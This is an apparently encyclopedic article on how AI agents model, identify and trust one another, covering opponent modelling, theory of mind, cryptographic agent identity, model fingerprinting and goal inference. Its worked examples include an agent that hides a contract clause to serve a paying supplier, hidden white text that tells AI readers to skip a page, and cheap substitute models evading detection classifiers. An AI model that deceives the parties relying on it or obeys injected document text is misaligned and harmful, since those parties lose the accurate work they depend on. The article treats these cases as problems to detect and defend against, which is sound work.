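# How AI agents model and trust one another

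## What does it mean for one AI agent to model and trust another?

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and pursues a task. When several agents work in the same place, each agent's results depend partly on what the others do, so an agent does better if it can predict them. Researchers call this agent modelling, or opponent modelling, an older name that comes from work on chess and other competitive games. Trust is a narrower idea, an agent's estimate that a partner is able and willing to do a particular thing. "Partner" here means any agent that another agent is trying to predict, including an opponent.

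Most agents now in use run on a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text. In *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues define such an agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary code that writes the model's prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its progress. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it runs in a loop of planning a step, acting and observing the outcome. They caution that words such as "plan" and "pursue" describe output that we would associate with planning or pursuing a goal in a person, whatever goes on inside the agent. The same goes for "want" and "believe" below.

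### The contract example

Suppose a small manufacturer has to decide by Friday whether to sign an eighty-page supply contract. Its planning agent needs a two-page summary of the obligations and risks, and two outside agents, A and B, offer to write one. The planning agent didn't build either of them and can't inspect their code, their instructions or the models they run on. It can judge them only by what they send back and what others report about them. The manufacturer is the planning agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation it acts for, and A and B have their own principals.

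The planning agent has to work out which company runs B, and whether the agent called B today is the same one as last month. It also has to work out what B wants, including whose interests B serves. It needs to know what B can do, since an agent that summarises news articles well may be poor at summarising indemnity clauses. Then it has to decide how far to rely on B's summary. It could recommend signing based on the summary alone, check a dozen clauses against the original, or send the whole contract to a lawyer.

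An agent can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Suppose A honestly reports everything it finds, and its provider gains nothing from a poor summary. But A loses track in long documents, which Reid and colleagues list as a common weakness of language models, and it misses a clause on page 61 that automatically renews the contract for five years. B reads contracts very well, but its provider earns a commission from the supplier, and B leaves out the same clause because the supplier doesn't want it noticed. The manufacturer receives the same defective summary either way. Knowing for certain which company runs A would not have helped, because A's fault has nothing to do with its identity.

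A long record might be enough to distinguish these two cases, but one summary is not. A's omissions should become more frequent as documents get longer, regardless of who drafted them, while B's should cluster in contracts from one supplier.

### What a model of another agent is

Albrecht and Stone's (2018) survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* defines a model as a function that takes part of the observed interaction history and returns a prediction about the modelled agent, such as its next action, its goal or its general class of behaviour. The planning agent can use a predicted action in its own planning. If it has only a predicted class, such as "careless", it can choose a strategy prepared in advance for that class. The definition doesn't require the model to resemble the modelled agent's inner workings, so a table counting that agent's past actions qualifies.

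The oldest method in the survey is such a table. In fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951, each player predicts that the other will act with the frequencies it has shown so far. If A left out an important clause in 6 of its last 40 summaries, the model predicts an omission with probability 0.15. That estimate could be badly wrong for a particular contract, since all six omissions may have come from contracts of more than fifty pages. Keeping separate counts for different circumstances can address this, but *n* features with *m* possible values each require up to *mⁿ* sets of counts. Ten yes-or-no features require up to 1,024 sets, and the planning agent has only 40 summaries to fill them.

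The difficulty of modelling a partner depends on what the modeller can safely assume. Write P(*a* | *H*) for the probability that the partner takes action *a* after the history *H*, the sequence of observations so far. A partner is deterministic if, for every history *H*, P(*a* | *H*) = 1 for some action *a*. Deterministic partners are much easier to plan around, because the same history always produces the same action, but they can still be hard to learn. Even when the partner is a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states and fixed rules for moving between them, the learning task is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Assuming determinism also excludes partners that make mistakes or randomise on purpose. Language models usually pick their words by random sampling, so A may catch the renewal clause on Monday and miss it on Tuesday.

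Behaviour may also be fixed or changing. The simplest fixed partner reacts only to the latest observation *oᵗ*, so that P(*a* | *H*) = P(*a* | *oᵗ*). A partner at the other extreme learns, perhaps by building its own model of the agent modelling it. Some methods cope with change by giving recent observations more weight. This helps with gradual drift, but it helps less if B's provider replaces its language model overnight, because the forty old summaries are then evidence about the previous model.

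Many methods also assume that the modeller knows the decision factors, the things the partner's choices depend on, or can recover them from the history. Albrecht and Stone warn that the modeller's predictions can be very unreliable if it can do neither. This is probably the assumption that fits language-model agents worst. B's behaviour depends on a commission agreement and perhaps on a line in its private instructions, and the planning agent has observed neither. It could still notice that B's omissions coincide with a certain supplier, but only if it had recorded the supplier's name.

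A modeller with more than one partner must ask whether the partners' choices are independent given the history *H*, meaning that P(*a*, *b* | *H*) = P(*a* | *H*) × P(*b* | *H*) for A's action *a* and B's action *b*. If so, it can model each partner separately. Comparing summaries from both agents is an easy safeguard if their errors are independent. But Reid and colleagues point out that one flaw can recur identically in every agent built to the same specification. If A and B run on the same language model, both may overlook page 61 for the same reason, so their agreement is weak evidence that the summaries are right.

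Goals matter too, since the same act means different things coming from a friend and from an adversary. B's silence about renewal suggests that the contract has no renewal clause if B is competent and shares the manufacturer's aims, but not if B serves the supplier. Finally, the modeller may see only part of what happens, like a poker player who cannot see the other players' cards. The planning agent sees B's summary but not what B read or was told before writing it.

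### Theory of mind

An agent can predict a partner's actions by inferring the partner's beliefs and goals, instead of predicting directly from past actions. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have it, defined it as attributing mental states to oneself and others. They called it a theory because people can't observe mental states directly but can use them to predict behaviour.

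In the classic false-belief test, a boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. Children are asked where he will look when he comes home. To answer correctly, a child has to predict Maxi's action from what Maxi believes, not from where the child knows the chocolate is. Van Duijn and colleagues recount that in the original 1983 study, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, while 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine did.

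Modelling beliefs and goals is useful to an artificial agent because they carry over to new situations. If B has never summarised a certain kind of contract, a table of counts has no entry for it. An agent that suspects B wants to please the supplier can still predict that B will omit whatever the supplier would like to hide. It can infer such a goal by asking which goals would make B's observed actions likely, which is the idea behind Bayesian goal inference. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) makes the related argument that theory of mind could help machines with rare situations, where observations are few, and could explain behaviour as well as predict it. Cuzzolin concedes that it is an open question how theory of mind makes up for missing observations if it is itself learned from observation.

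Psychologists disagree about how people model other minds. According to theory-theory, people hold something like a scientific theory of other minds and revise it with experience, while according to simulation theory, they ask what they would do in the other's place. Cuzzolin recommends simulation as a starting point when an agent has no evidence about a new partner. Simulation takes little computation, and it works to the extent that the two agents are alike. A planning agent that would never hide a clause will expect the same of B if it relies on simulation.

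Predicting a partner is also different from responding well to it. Matthew Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict a partner literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to it functional theory of mind. In an example of theirs that Van Duijn and colleagues cite, a rock-paper-scissors player correctly predicts that the opponent will play rock again, then plays scissors, which loses to rock. Similarly, a planning agent that writes "B may favour the supplier" in its notes but forwards B's summary unchecked has only literal theory of mind.

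### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean an opinion, a willingness to take a risk, or the act of taking it. Researchers have defined it in all three ways. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of how people come to depend on autopilots and similar systems, collects these definitions and proposes a way to sort them. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and reliance as a behaviour. Trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. For example, an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. The planning agent could likewise trust A but do without it because the contract is only two pages long. It could also have doubts about both agents but use one anyway because the Friday deadline has arrived.

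Trustworthiness is the partner's actual ability and willingness, regardless of what anyone believes about them. Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In their example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Both examples involve people and machines, and what Lee and See report about human feelings may not transfer to software. Their definitions still apply to software because they require only an estimate, a fact to compare it with, and an act.

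Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) argue in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* that an agent's estimate of whether a partner will succeed rests on separate beliefs, chiefly about the partner's competence and its disposition to do what is needed, and that these call for different responses. They grant that if trust were only a number, the economist Oliver Williamson would be right that talk of trust in commerce adds nothing to the calculation of risk. Suppose the planning agent puts A's willingness at 0.95 and its ability at 0.6, and B's the other way round. Multiplying the two, as Castelfranchi and Falcone do, gives 0.57 for both agents. The planning agent can improve its chances with A by sending the contract in ten short pieces, but that does not help with B, which needs a different incentive or a check by someone the supplier does not pay. If the contract arrived as an illegible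 scan, neither agent is at fault and the planning agent needs a better copy.

Williamson's number is enough for an agent that must choose once between fixed offers and can't influence the outcome. But most agents can split a task, ask for sources or buy a second opinion, and to make these choices they need the parts that make up the number.

The decision to rely also depends on the stakes. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that some losses may be too large to risk however unlikely they are, so they add a limit on acceptable damage. The planning agent might therefore accept A's summary of a cleaning contract but refuse to act on its summary of a merger agreement, even with the same opinion of A. On their account, an agent has enough evidence about a partner once the burden of gathering more would outweigh its value to the decision. Beyond that point, caution wastes time and can make the agent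 pass over good partners.

### Where the subject came from

Game theorists were the first to model opponents, with fictitious play. Chess programs long did without a model of the opponent because they followed the minimax principle, which is to choose the move that does best against a perfect adversary. By the 1980s and 1990s, researchers were pointing out that real players have limitations, and that a program with a model of those limitations could do better than minimax. An AI agent that treated every agent it might delegate to as a perfect adversary would be safe in the same way, but it would never delegate a task it couldn't fully check.

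A separate line of research began with how people understand human action. *The plan recognition problem* (Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, 1978) presented BELIEVER, a system and psychological theory of how observers infer a person's goal and organise the person's actions into a plan. Designers of dialogue systems soon used similar methods to infer what a user wanted. Work on trust came from distributed artificial intelligence, the study of programs that solve problems together. Marsh's doctoral thesis, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994), set out a formalism that programmers could build into artificial agents and tested it on a population of simple trusting agents. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (2026) still names two dominant approaches to trust among agents, the computational approach that began with Marsh and the socio-cognitive approach of Falcone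 and Castelfranchi. These communities rarely read one another's work. When Albrecht and Stone compared existing surveys of opponent modelling, each written for a particular domain, they found little overlap in the works cited.

Business practice has not fully caught up with the contract example. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents to one another, apart from coding agents that launch helpers to work on parts of a task. However, consumers' agents had begun to use companies' customer services. The grounds for trust depend on the setting. Inside one organisation, trust can rest on provenance, because the organisation knows every agent directly. Between organisations that have signed up to common rules, participation in the shared framework is grounds for trust. On the open internet, an agent can judge its partner only by its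 behaviour, which is easy to manipulate, and a partner that cheats can return under another name with no history.

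## How does an agent know which agent it is dealing with?

Whether B can cheat the manufacturer and then return under another name depends on what "B" refers to. It could be a language model, one running copy of a program, the company that runs the program, or the party the program serves. Any of these can change while the others stay the same, and the planning agent needs to know each of them for a different decision.

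### Model, instance, operator and principal

The model is the trained network, a large file of numbers called weights. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) treats two deployments of the same weights as one identity at this level, even if they behave differently. The planning agent needs to know which models A and B run on when it decides whether a second opinion from B would be independent of A's.

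An instance is one run of an agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines it roughly as a single chat session, with one user and one history of interaction. Instances of the same agent can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one of them. If the supplier hides a line of white text in the contract that tells any AI reader to skip page 61, it affects only the instances that read that file. The manufacturer therefore needs to know which instance wrote each summary before deciding which summaries to throw away.

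The operator is the company that runs the agent. It can switch the agent off, and it is the company the manufacturer would complain to or sue over a missed clause. The principal may be someone else. For example, B's operator might be a reputable software firm that has rented B to the supplier. The manufacturer could then expect competent work and a prompt refund if something broke, but its planning agent still shouldn't tell B the highest price the manufacturer would pay.

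Otsuka and colleagues also distinguish the agent's configuration, which includes its tools, credentials and system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). They place most identity-related weaknesses in the configuration, because an attacker can inject instructions or steal a credential without changing the model.

### Signatures and delegated authority

B can identify itself with a cryptographic key pair, which is more reliable than stating its name because anyone could claim that name. B's provider generates two linked numbers, keeps one secret (the private key) and publishes the other (the public key). B's software uses the private key to compute a signature for each outgoing message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and forging a signature without the private key is infeasible.

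*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) applies this to agents that contact websites. Each request carries a signature, a list of the message parts the signature covers, an expiry time and the web address where the provider publishes its keys. The receiving server fetches the key from that address and checks the signature. The address, rather than the key, identifies B, so the provider can replace an old key without losing B's history. To do this, the provider publishes the new key beside the old one and later deletes the old one.

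B also needs permission to open the contract in the manufacturer's document store. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends OAuth 2.0, a framework that many websites already use to let one application access a user's data in another. A manager at the manufacturer logs in to an authorisation server and approves B's request. The server issues a one-time code, which B exchanges for an access token after proving its own identity. The token records that B is the agent, that it acts for the manager, what it may do and until when. The document store checks all this before it releases the contract.

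B never sees the manager's password, which is an improvement on current practice. *Back to the Future*, a post by two staff members of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says people commonly give agents their own passwords. The logs then can't distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. Kasselman and colleagues also bar the language model itself from seeing any credentials, since hidden text in a document could cause it to disclose them.

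If B hires a helper to translate an annex, the helper's token should permit no more than B's own. Each step in a chain of delegation must narrow the authority. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for checking this across several steps.

Suppose the manager changes her mind on Thursday. Kasselman and colleagues rely mainly on credentials that expire quickly, so that a cancelled one does little damage. They add notifications of cancellations, and any service that learns of one must stop honouring the token without undue delay. Meunier and Major don't define a way to revoke keys. If a thief copies B's key, the provider can only delete it from the published list, and each website will go on accepting the key until it next refreshes its copy of the list. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), which proposes tokens whose permissions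 can only narrow as agents pass them on, leaves revocation as an open design question.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature on B's message proves that someone with a key from B's published list signed the parts of the message that the signature covers. Meunier and Major state explicitly that the signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request.

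The protocol's minimum signature covers the name of the receiving site and the address of the keys, but not the body of the message. So anyone who observes such a request can attach a different summary and send it to the same site until the signature expires, which should happen within 24 hours. To protect the summary, B must also sign a digest, a short value that its software computes from the text.

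Chan and colleagues identify several conditions for relying on an agent's ID. The ID must arrive unaltered, come from its claimed author, and belong to the instance that presents it, since an attacker could attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Existing techniques can verify all three. The recipient must also trust the ID's author, which cryptography cannot ensure.

A valid signature doesn't establish an agent's intent or competence. A and B can both validly sign summaries that omit page 61. Even if white text in the contract has hijacked the instance, the signature stays valid because the key is unaffected. Otsuka and colleagues add that, because a model's outputs vary, verifying what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) accordingly puts the claim of reliability in a separate document from the identity credential. But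 if the manufacturer later sues over the renewal clause, the signature will make it hard for B's provider to deny that the summary came from B.

### Standards and proposals in 2026

None of the agent-specific work was a finished standard by early December 2026. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, circulates proposals as drafts that lapse after six months. Meunier and Major's draft is active in an IETF working group and was last updated on 1 September. Another group, on software identity, has adopted the July draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. Work on tracing delegation is less advanced. In July the IETF declined a request for a session on it, Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026). Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When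 We Identify an AI Agent?* that a session of that name took place at the IETF's later meeting in San Francisco.

In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST is still deciding whether a demonstration is the right output and is inviting comments on the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which also has a summary of the responses.

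Researchers have proposed richer identifiers. Chan and colleagues would give each instance an ID that combines a unique string with attributes such as the operator's name, safety certificates and past incidents. If an instance launched others, their IDs would point back to it, so that an investigator could trace a group of agents to its source. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments for now. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet, and suggests mapping between them. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking an agent's authority at every transaction against the organisation's current records and spending limits, then issuing a single-use credential. It also describes payment protocols that companies have already released,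 including one from Google that ties a user's signed authorisation to the contents of a particular purchase.

Ordinary practice lags well behind. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which work like passwords for programs but don't identify who is using them.

### Recognising a model from its output

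If an agent has no trustworthy declaration of which model it is dealing with, it can look for that model's habits in the model's writing. Asking the model is unreliable. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that a DeepSeek model introduced itself as ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations.

Small, irrelevant choices are more revealing. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked 94 models to answer prompts such as "Name a smell" with one word, and counted how often each model gave each answer. To identify an unknown model from a set of answers, the method gives every candidate *m* the score

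Σ log [ (*n* + 0.1) / (*N* + 0.1*V*) ],

where the sum runs over the answers, *n* is how often *m* gave that answer before, *N* is how many times *m* answered that question and *V* is the number of distinct answers from all models, plus one. The highest score wins. Suppose one model said "petrichor" five times out of six, another never did, and *V* is 20. A single "petrichor" then has probability 5.1/8, or about 0.64, under the first model and 0.1/8, or about 0.013, under the second, which favours the first by 51 to 1.

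Forty answers were enough to identify the right model 92.5% of the time, against 1.1% by chance. Adding a system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 points. Parikh then tested 96 endpoints (points of access to a model) on OpenRouter, a marketplace where many companies serve the same open models. Ninety-two matched the model they advertised. One that advertised Llama 4 Maverick was serving Gemma 4. Another mismatch probably came from a model running with its reasoning turned off, and two remained unexplained. The audit cost $7.20, so if the providers of A and B let the planning agent ask about smells, it could afford to check whether the two run on the same model.

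*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) identifies an agent's base model from ordinary conversation, without special questions. A "detective" model talked with agents built on six base models, mostly about customer support and negotiation. After a few turns, a classifier that used word patterns, character patterns and features such as punctuation identified the base model with 98% accuracy, compared with 17% by chance. However, the six were small or older models, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The classifier also needs labelled conversations from every candidate, so it can't identify a model it wasn't trained on.

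Their other method tests only whether two conversations came from the same agent, meaning the same model with the same system prompt. They measured it by AUC, the probability that a random matching pair scores higher than a random non-matching pair. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For system prompts absent from the training data, the AUC was 0.77 with one pair of conversations and 0.94 with 50 conversations per agent. It was 0.93 for the chatbots of five airlines and 0.87 for suspected scammers. This is probably the more useful method for the planning agent, since it could show that today's B differs from last month's even if nobody knows what either one runs on.

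### How one model can pass for another

All these methods assume that a model's habits stay the same. Tian tested that assumption in a case where a reseller of model access can save money by switching models mid-conversation. The reseller answers the first four turns with the expensive model the customer pays for, then uses a cheaper one for the rest. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, this cut the reseller's bill by 52% to 61%.

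The cheaper substitute model reads the earlier turns before it replies and picks up their style. Tian trained a neural classifier to tell models apart and set it so that it would wrongly flag about one in twenty of the claimed model's own replies. The table shows the share of the substitute's replies that the classifier flagged.

| Claimed model | Substitute | In the substitute's own conversation | After taking over |
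|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | MiniMax M3 | 97% | 55% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | 97% | 94% |

The effect depends on which model came first, and Tian found that a simpler classifier's performance fell sharply with both. Retraining on handed-over conversations raised the detection rate to 83% when DeepSeek replaced Sonnet, but it did not improve detection of MiniMax, which the classifier had never seen.

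Tian traced the effect to the style of the earlier turns rather than to copied text. Much of the shift disappeared when another model reworded those turns. When the rewording imitated a third model, the substitute's replies shifted towards that model instead. The influence was still present six turns after the handover.

Direct probes, such as asking for a random digit, detected every substitute. But they also flagged models that had not been replaced, because a long conversation changes a model's answers. Gemma's most common "random" digit was 3 in fresh conversations and 7 in long ones. An auditor who had calibrated on fresh conversations would have flagged the genuine Gemma in every long session and the genuine Sonnet in 28% of them.

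In Tian's remedy, the auditor sends the same conversation so far to the genuine model several times and checks where the suspect reply ranks among the genuine ones. With four genuine replies, an honest reply has a one-in-five chance of looking the least authentic, but this would happen four turns in a row in only about one in 625 honest sessions. The test therefore combines the ranks over several turns. After four turns, it caught 81% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions, and it cost about $0.45 for Sonnet.

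This suits a customer who rents a model and so has the whole conversation. But the planning agent can't see B's system prompt or anything B read beforehand, so it can't reproduce the history that shaped B's reply.

### Why cheap names defeat a memory of past conduct

Suppose the planning agent asks for ten summaries and goes with the majority. B's provider can register nine more names, each with its own key pair, and submit ten summaries that omit page 61. All ten signatures will be valid, because they prove only that there are ten keys, not ten companies. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, and *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists it among the dangers of identity systems that can't tell agents from people. Limiting each agent to one name is hard because anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once. Otsuka and colleagues see no way to enforce uniqueness without tying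 each copy to particular hardware.

A provider can also use its names one after another, dropping each when it gets a bad record. Suppose the supplier pays B's provider €5,000 to hide the clause, and a new web domain costs €15. The bad record deters the provider only if it would lose at least €4,985 in business by starting again without a history. The planning agent and others like it can cause that loss by giving newcomers only small jobs, but then honest newcomers lose business too. If the agents don't restrict newcomers, a provider with a bad record can start again under a new name and lose almost nothing.

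Meunier and Major concede that an agent can abandon one address and set up another. Their protocol is meant for honest agents that want websites to recognise them, and it doesn't try to prevent this. A long good record under one name is still informative, because its owner had a reason to keep the name, but the planning agent can infer very little from the absence of a bad record. Methods that calculate trust from past conduct and strategies that reward past cooperation share this weakness.

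The usual remedy is to tie an agent's name to something hard to replace. The NIST post recommends binding each agent's identity to the user or system that operates it. A registered company costs more to replace than a web domain, though someone determined to cheat can register another. Proof of personhood, a set of techniques for showing that an account belongs to a unique human without revealing who it is, could limit how many agents one person runs, but as Chan and colleagues point out, it doesn't identify the AI system.

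Fingerprinting might help link an old name to a new one, as White and colleagues did with the scammers. But the provider can change the system prompt or the model along with the name. And two unrelated firms that bought the same ready-made agent would look like one culprit.

### The privacy objection

An identifier that ties an agent to its bad record also lets others track its owner. Flanagan worries that services could link the activities of a person's agents across contexts, and that agents reveal more than web browsing does. Visits to several airline websites show an interest in flying, while the instructions to an agent might show that the traveller has a medical condition, a tight budget and a job interview that the current employer doesn't know about. Companies have the same problem on a smaller scale, since a supplier that recognised the manufacturer's planning agent across the market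 could work out that the manufacturer was looking for a replacement. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users, or steal the IDs.

One answer is to identify the software rather than the person. Meunier and Major advise that a key should represent a role or a company, never an individual. This works well when thousands of customers share one operator's agent, but badly for someone who runs a personal agent at their own web address.

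An agent can also prove that it is authorized without revealing who authorized it. A hotel needs to know that someone with a valid means of payment approved the booking, but Flanagan accepts that it doesn't need to know who. Kasselman and colleagues recommend short-lived tokens that work with only one recipient and disclose only what that recipient needs. Chan and colleagues suggest that an ID could reveal a user's name only to government authorities, although they admit that anyone who obtains this information may pass it on.

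Identification can also remain optional. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most justified when an agent moves money or contacts real people, and they want services to stay open to agents without IDs. Keeping IDs optional protects users only as long as services don't quietly start turning away unsigned agents, and Meunier and Major leave that decision to each website.

These replies are fairly convincing for users, but they conflict with the need to remember cheats, because whatever stops websites from sharing information about customers also protects fraudsters. It would be sensible to require lasting identifiers from operators that sell services, such as B's provider, and to let customers' agents show only that they have authority to buy. This would not protect the privacy of a freelancer who sells the services of a single agent, because the operator's public record would be a record of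 one person's working life.

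## How can an agent infer what another agent wants?

Even a perfect credential shows only whom an agent works for, not what it is trying to achieve. Suppose the planning agent now has to negotiate the contract price with the supplier's selling agent. The supplier may need cash and want a quick sale, or it may be holding out for a high price. A supplier that needs cash has good reason to hide it, so the planning agent can't just ask. It has to infer the goal from what the selling agent does.

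### Inverse planning

A planner starts from a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. Inverse planning starts from the actions and works out which goals would explain them. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, developed it as an account of how people understand one another. The observer assumes that its partner acts roughly rationally, computes how likely the observed actions *a*₁ to *aₜ* would be under each candidate goal *g*, and updates by Bayes' rule:

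P(*g* | *a*₁, …, *aₜ*) ∝ P(*g*) × P(*a*₁ | *g*) × … × P(*aₜ* | *g*)

P(*g*) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the partner has acted. The sign ∝ means that the observer computes the right-hand side for every candidate goal and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

A perfectly rational partner would never choose a worse action when a better one was available. If the observer assumed such a partner, a single mistake would cut the probability of the true goal to zero for good. The softmax choice rule allows for mistakes:

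P(*a* | *g*) = exp(*β* *Q*(*a*, *g*)) / Σ exp(*β* *Q*(*a*′, *g*))

*Q*(*a*, *g*) is the value of action *a* to a partner with goal *g*, and the sum runs over all the actions *a*′ available to the partner. The number *β* expresses how consistently the partner picks the best action. At *β* = 0 it chooses at random, and at high values it almost always picks the best action.

Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze and asked which of three marked places it was heading for. In some mazes, the dot went around the end of a solid wall on a path equally short for places A and B, and people rated the two about equally likely. When the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B, people who saw the dot take the same path thought B much less likely. Their model also gave B a much lower probability, because a dot heading there would probably have used the gap. An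 observer can therefore learn from the options a partner passes up, if it knows what they were.

### The selling agent's concessions

Suppose the planning agent gives each of the supplier's two possible goals a prior of 0.5. It estimates that in any round of bargaining, the selling agent would lower its price with probability 0.8 if it wanted a quick sale and 0.3 if it was holding out. The selling agent lowers its price. The probability of a quick sale becomes

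0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

After a second concession, the probability that the selling agent wants a quick sale is 0.5 × 0.8² / (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.3²), or about 0.88. The planning agent can also average over both possible goals to predict a 74% chance of a third concession (0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.3). If the selling agent refuses instead, the probability that it wants a quick sale falls to 0.67.

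The estimates 0.8 and 0.3 depend on *β*, which represents how consistent the planning agent thinks the selling agent is. Doubling *β* in the softmax rule would change them to 0.94 and 0.16, and one concession would then raise the probability that the selling agent wants a quick sale to 0.86 instead of 0.73. An observer that overestimates its partner's consistency will therefore be too confident about what its partner wants.

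The calculation also treats the two concessions as separate pieces of evidence. This would be wrong if the supplier had told its agent to start high, concede twice and then stop, regardless of the supplier's finances. Both concessions would then come from one decision, which the planning agent would have counted twice.

*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses the softmax rule but notes that the rule accounts only for unsystematic deviations from the best action, not for other forms of approximate rationality. A selling agent that always splits the difference between the last two offers isn't making random mistakes, so an observer using the rule would misread it. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) addresses one systematic limitation by modelling a partner that plans only a little way ahead, acts,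 and then plans again. This method can infer a goal even from a plan that runs into a dead end and has to backtrack, which would be hard to explain if the partner were assumed to have unlimited foresight.

### Counting, types, plans and learned predictors

The planning agent could count the other agent's past actions instead of inferring its goals, as in fictitious play. This needs many comparable observations, which negotiation in ordinary language rarely provides because almost no message occurs twice. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the counts with a second language model, which reads the earlier negotiations, summarises the opponent's habits and then plays the opponent's part. The agent drafts several possible moves, simulates the rest of the negotiation for each, and makes the move with the best simulated result.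 Where the opponent's reaction is uncertain, the simulator is prompted to lean towards one that favours the agent, so that the agent tries unfamiliar moves. The method improved results over repeated rounds of two bargaining games. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Flash agents mostly did no better in the last five of 20 rounds than in the first five, even though they could read the full record of their earlier rounds.

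Type-based reasoning needs far fewer observations. The modeller starts with a fixed set of types and uses Bayes' rule to find which one fits. Each type is a rule that gives the probability of every action after any history. Unlike inverse planning, this method doesn't derive those probabilities from a goal. An expert can write the types, or the modeller can learn them from previous partners. If the set contains the true type or a similar one, a few actions may be enough to find it, according to Albrecht and Stone.

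A type can also describe more than a single goal. In *TERMS-Bench*, a test of bargaining agents by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), the simulated counterpart's type consists of the worst price it will accept, its urgency on a scale from 0 to 1, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. The right response depends on the type, because an urgent seller with high costs can't lower its price much further, however long the buyer waits, while an aggressive seller with low costs may be bluffing.

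Plan recognition means inferring the whole plan behind a series of actions. Many methods need a plan library, which breaks each goal into steps and records which steps must come first. If the selling agent asks when the manufacturer's present contract ends, how much stock it holds and how long it would take to approve another supplier, the three questions might match a plan in the library to delay until the manufacturer runs short. Plan recognition predicts a partner's goal better than its next message, because the steps of a plan can often be taken in several orders. Libraries are tedious to write, and a partner may follow a plan that nobody included. Albrecht and Stone describe an alternative by Ramírez and Geffner that needs only a list of possible goals and a model of what each action does. A planning program finds the most efficient way to reach each goal, and then the most efficient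 way that includes the observed actions. The smaller the difference in efficiency, the more likely the goal.

A neural network can learn to predict what another agent will do without a hand-written model of planning. The best-known early example, from *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2018), was trained on the behaviour of many artificial agents in small grid worlds. One part of the network summarised an agent's behaviour in past episodes, another summarised the current episode, and a third used both summaries to predict the agent's next action. The network could adjust to an unfamiliar agent after a few episodes, and it predicted that agents would act on false beliefs when an object had moved without their seeing it. However, a network of this kind needs training data from many agents that resemble its future partners. The researchers could generate those agents themselves,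 but the planning agent has no comparable record of the selling agents it will meet.

### Explicit models for language-model agents

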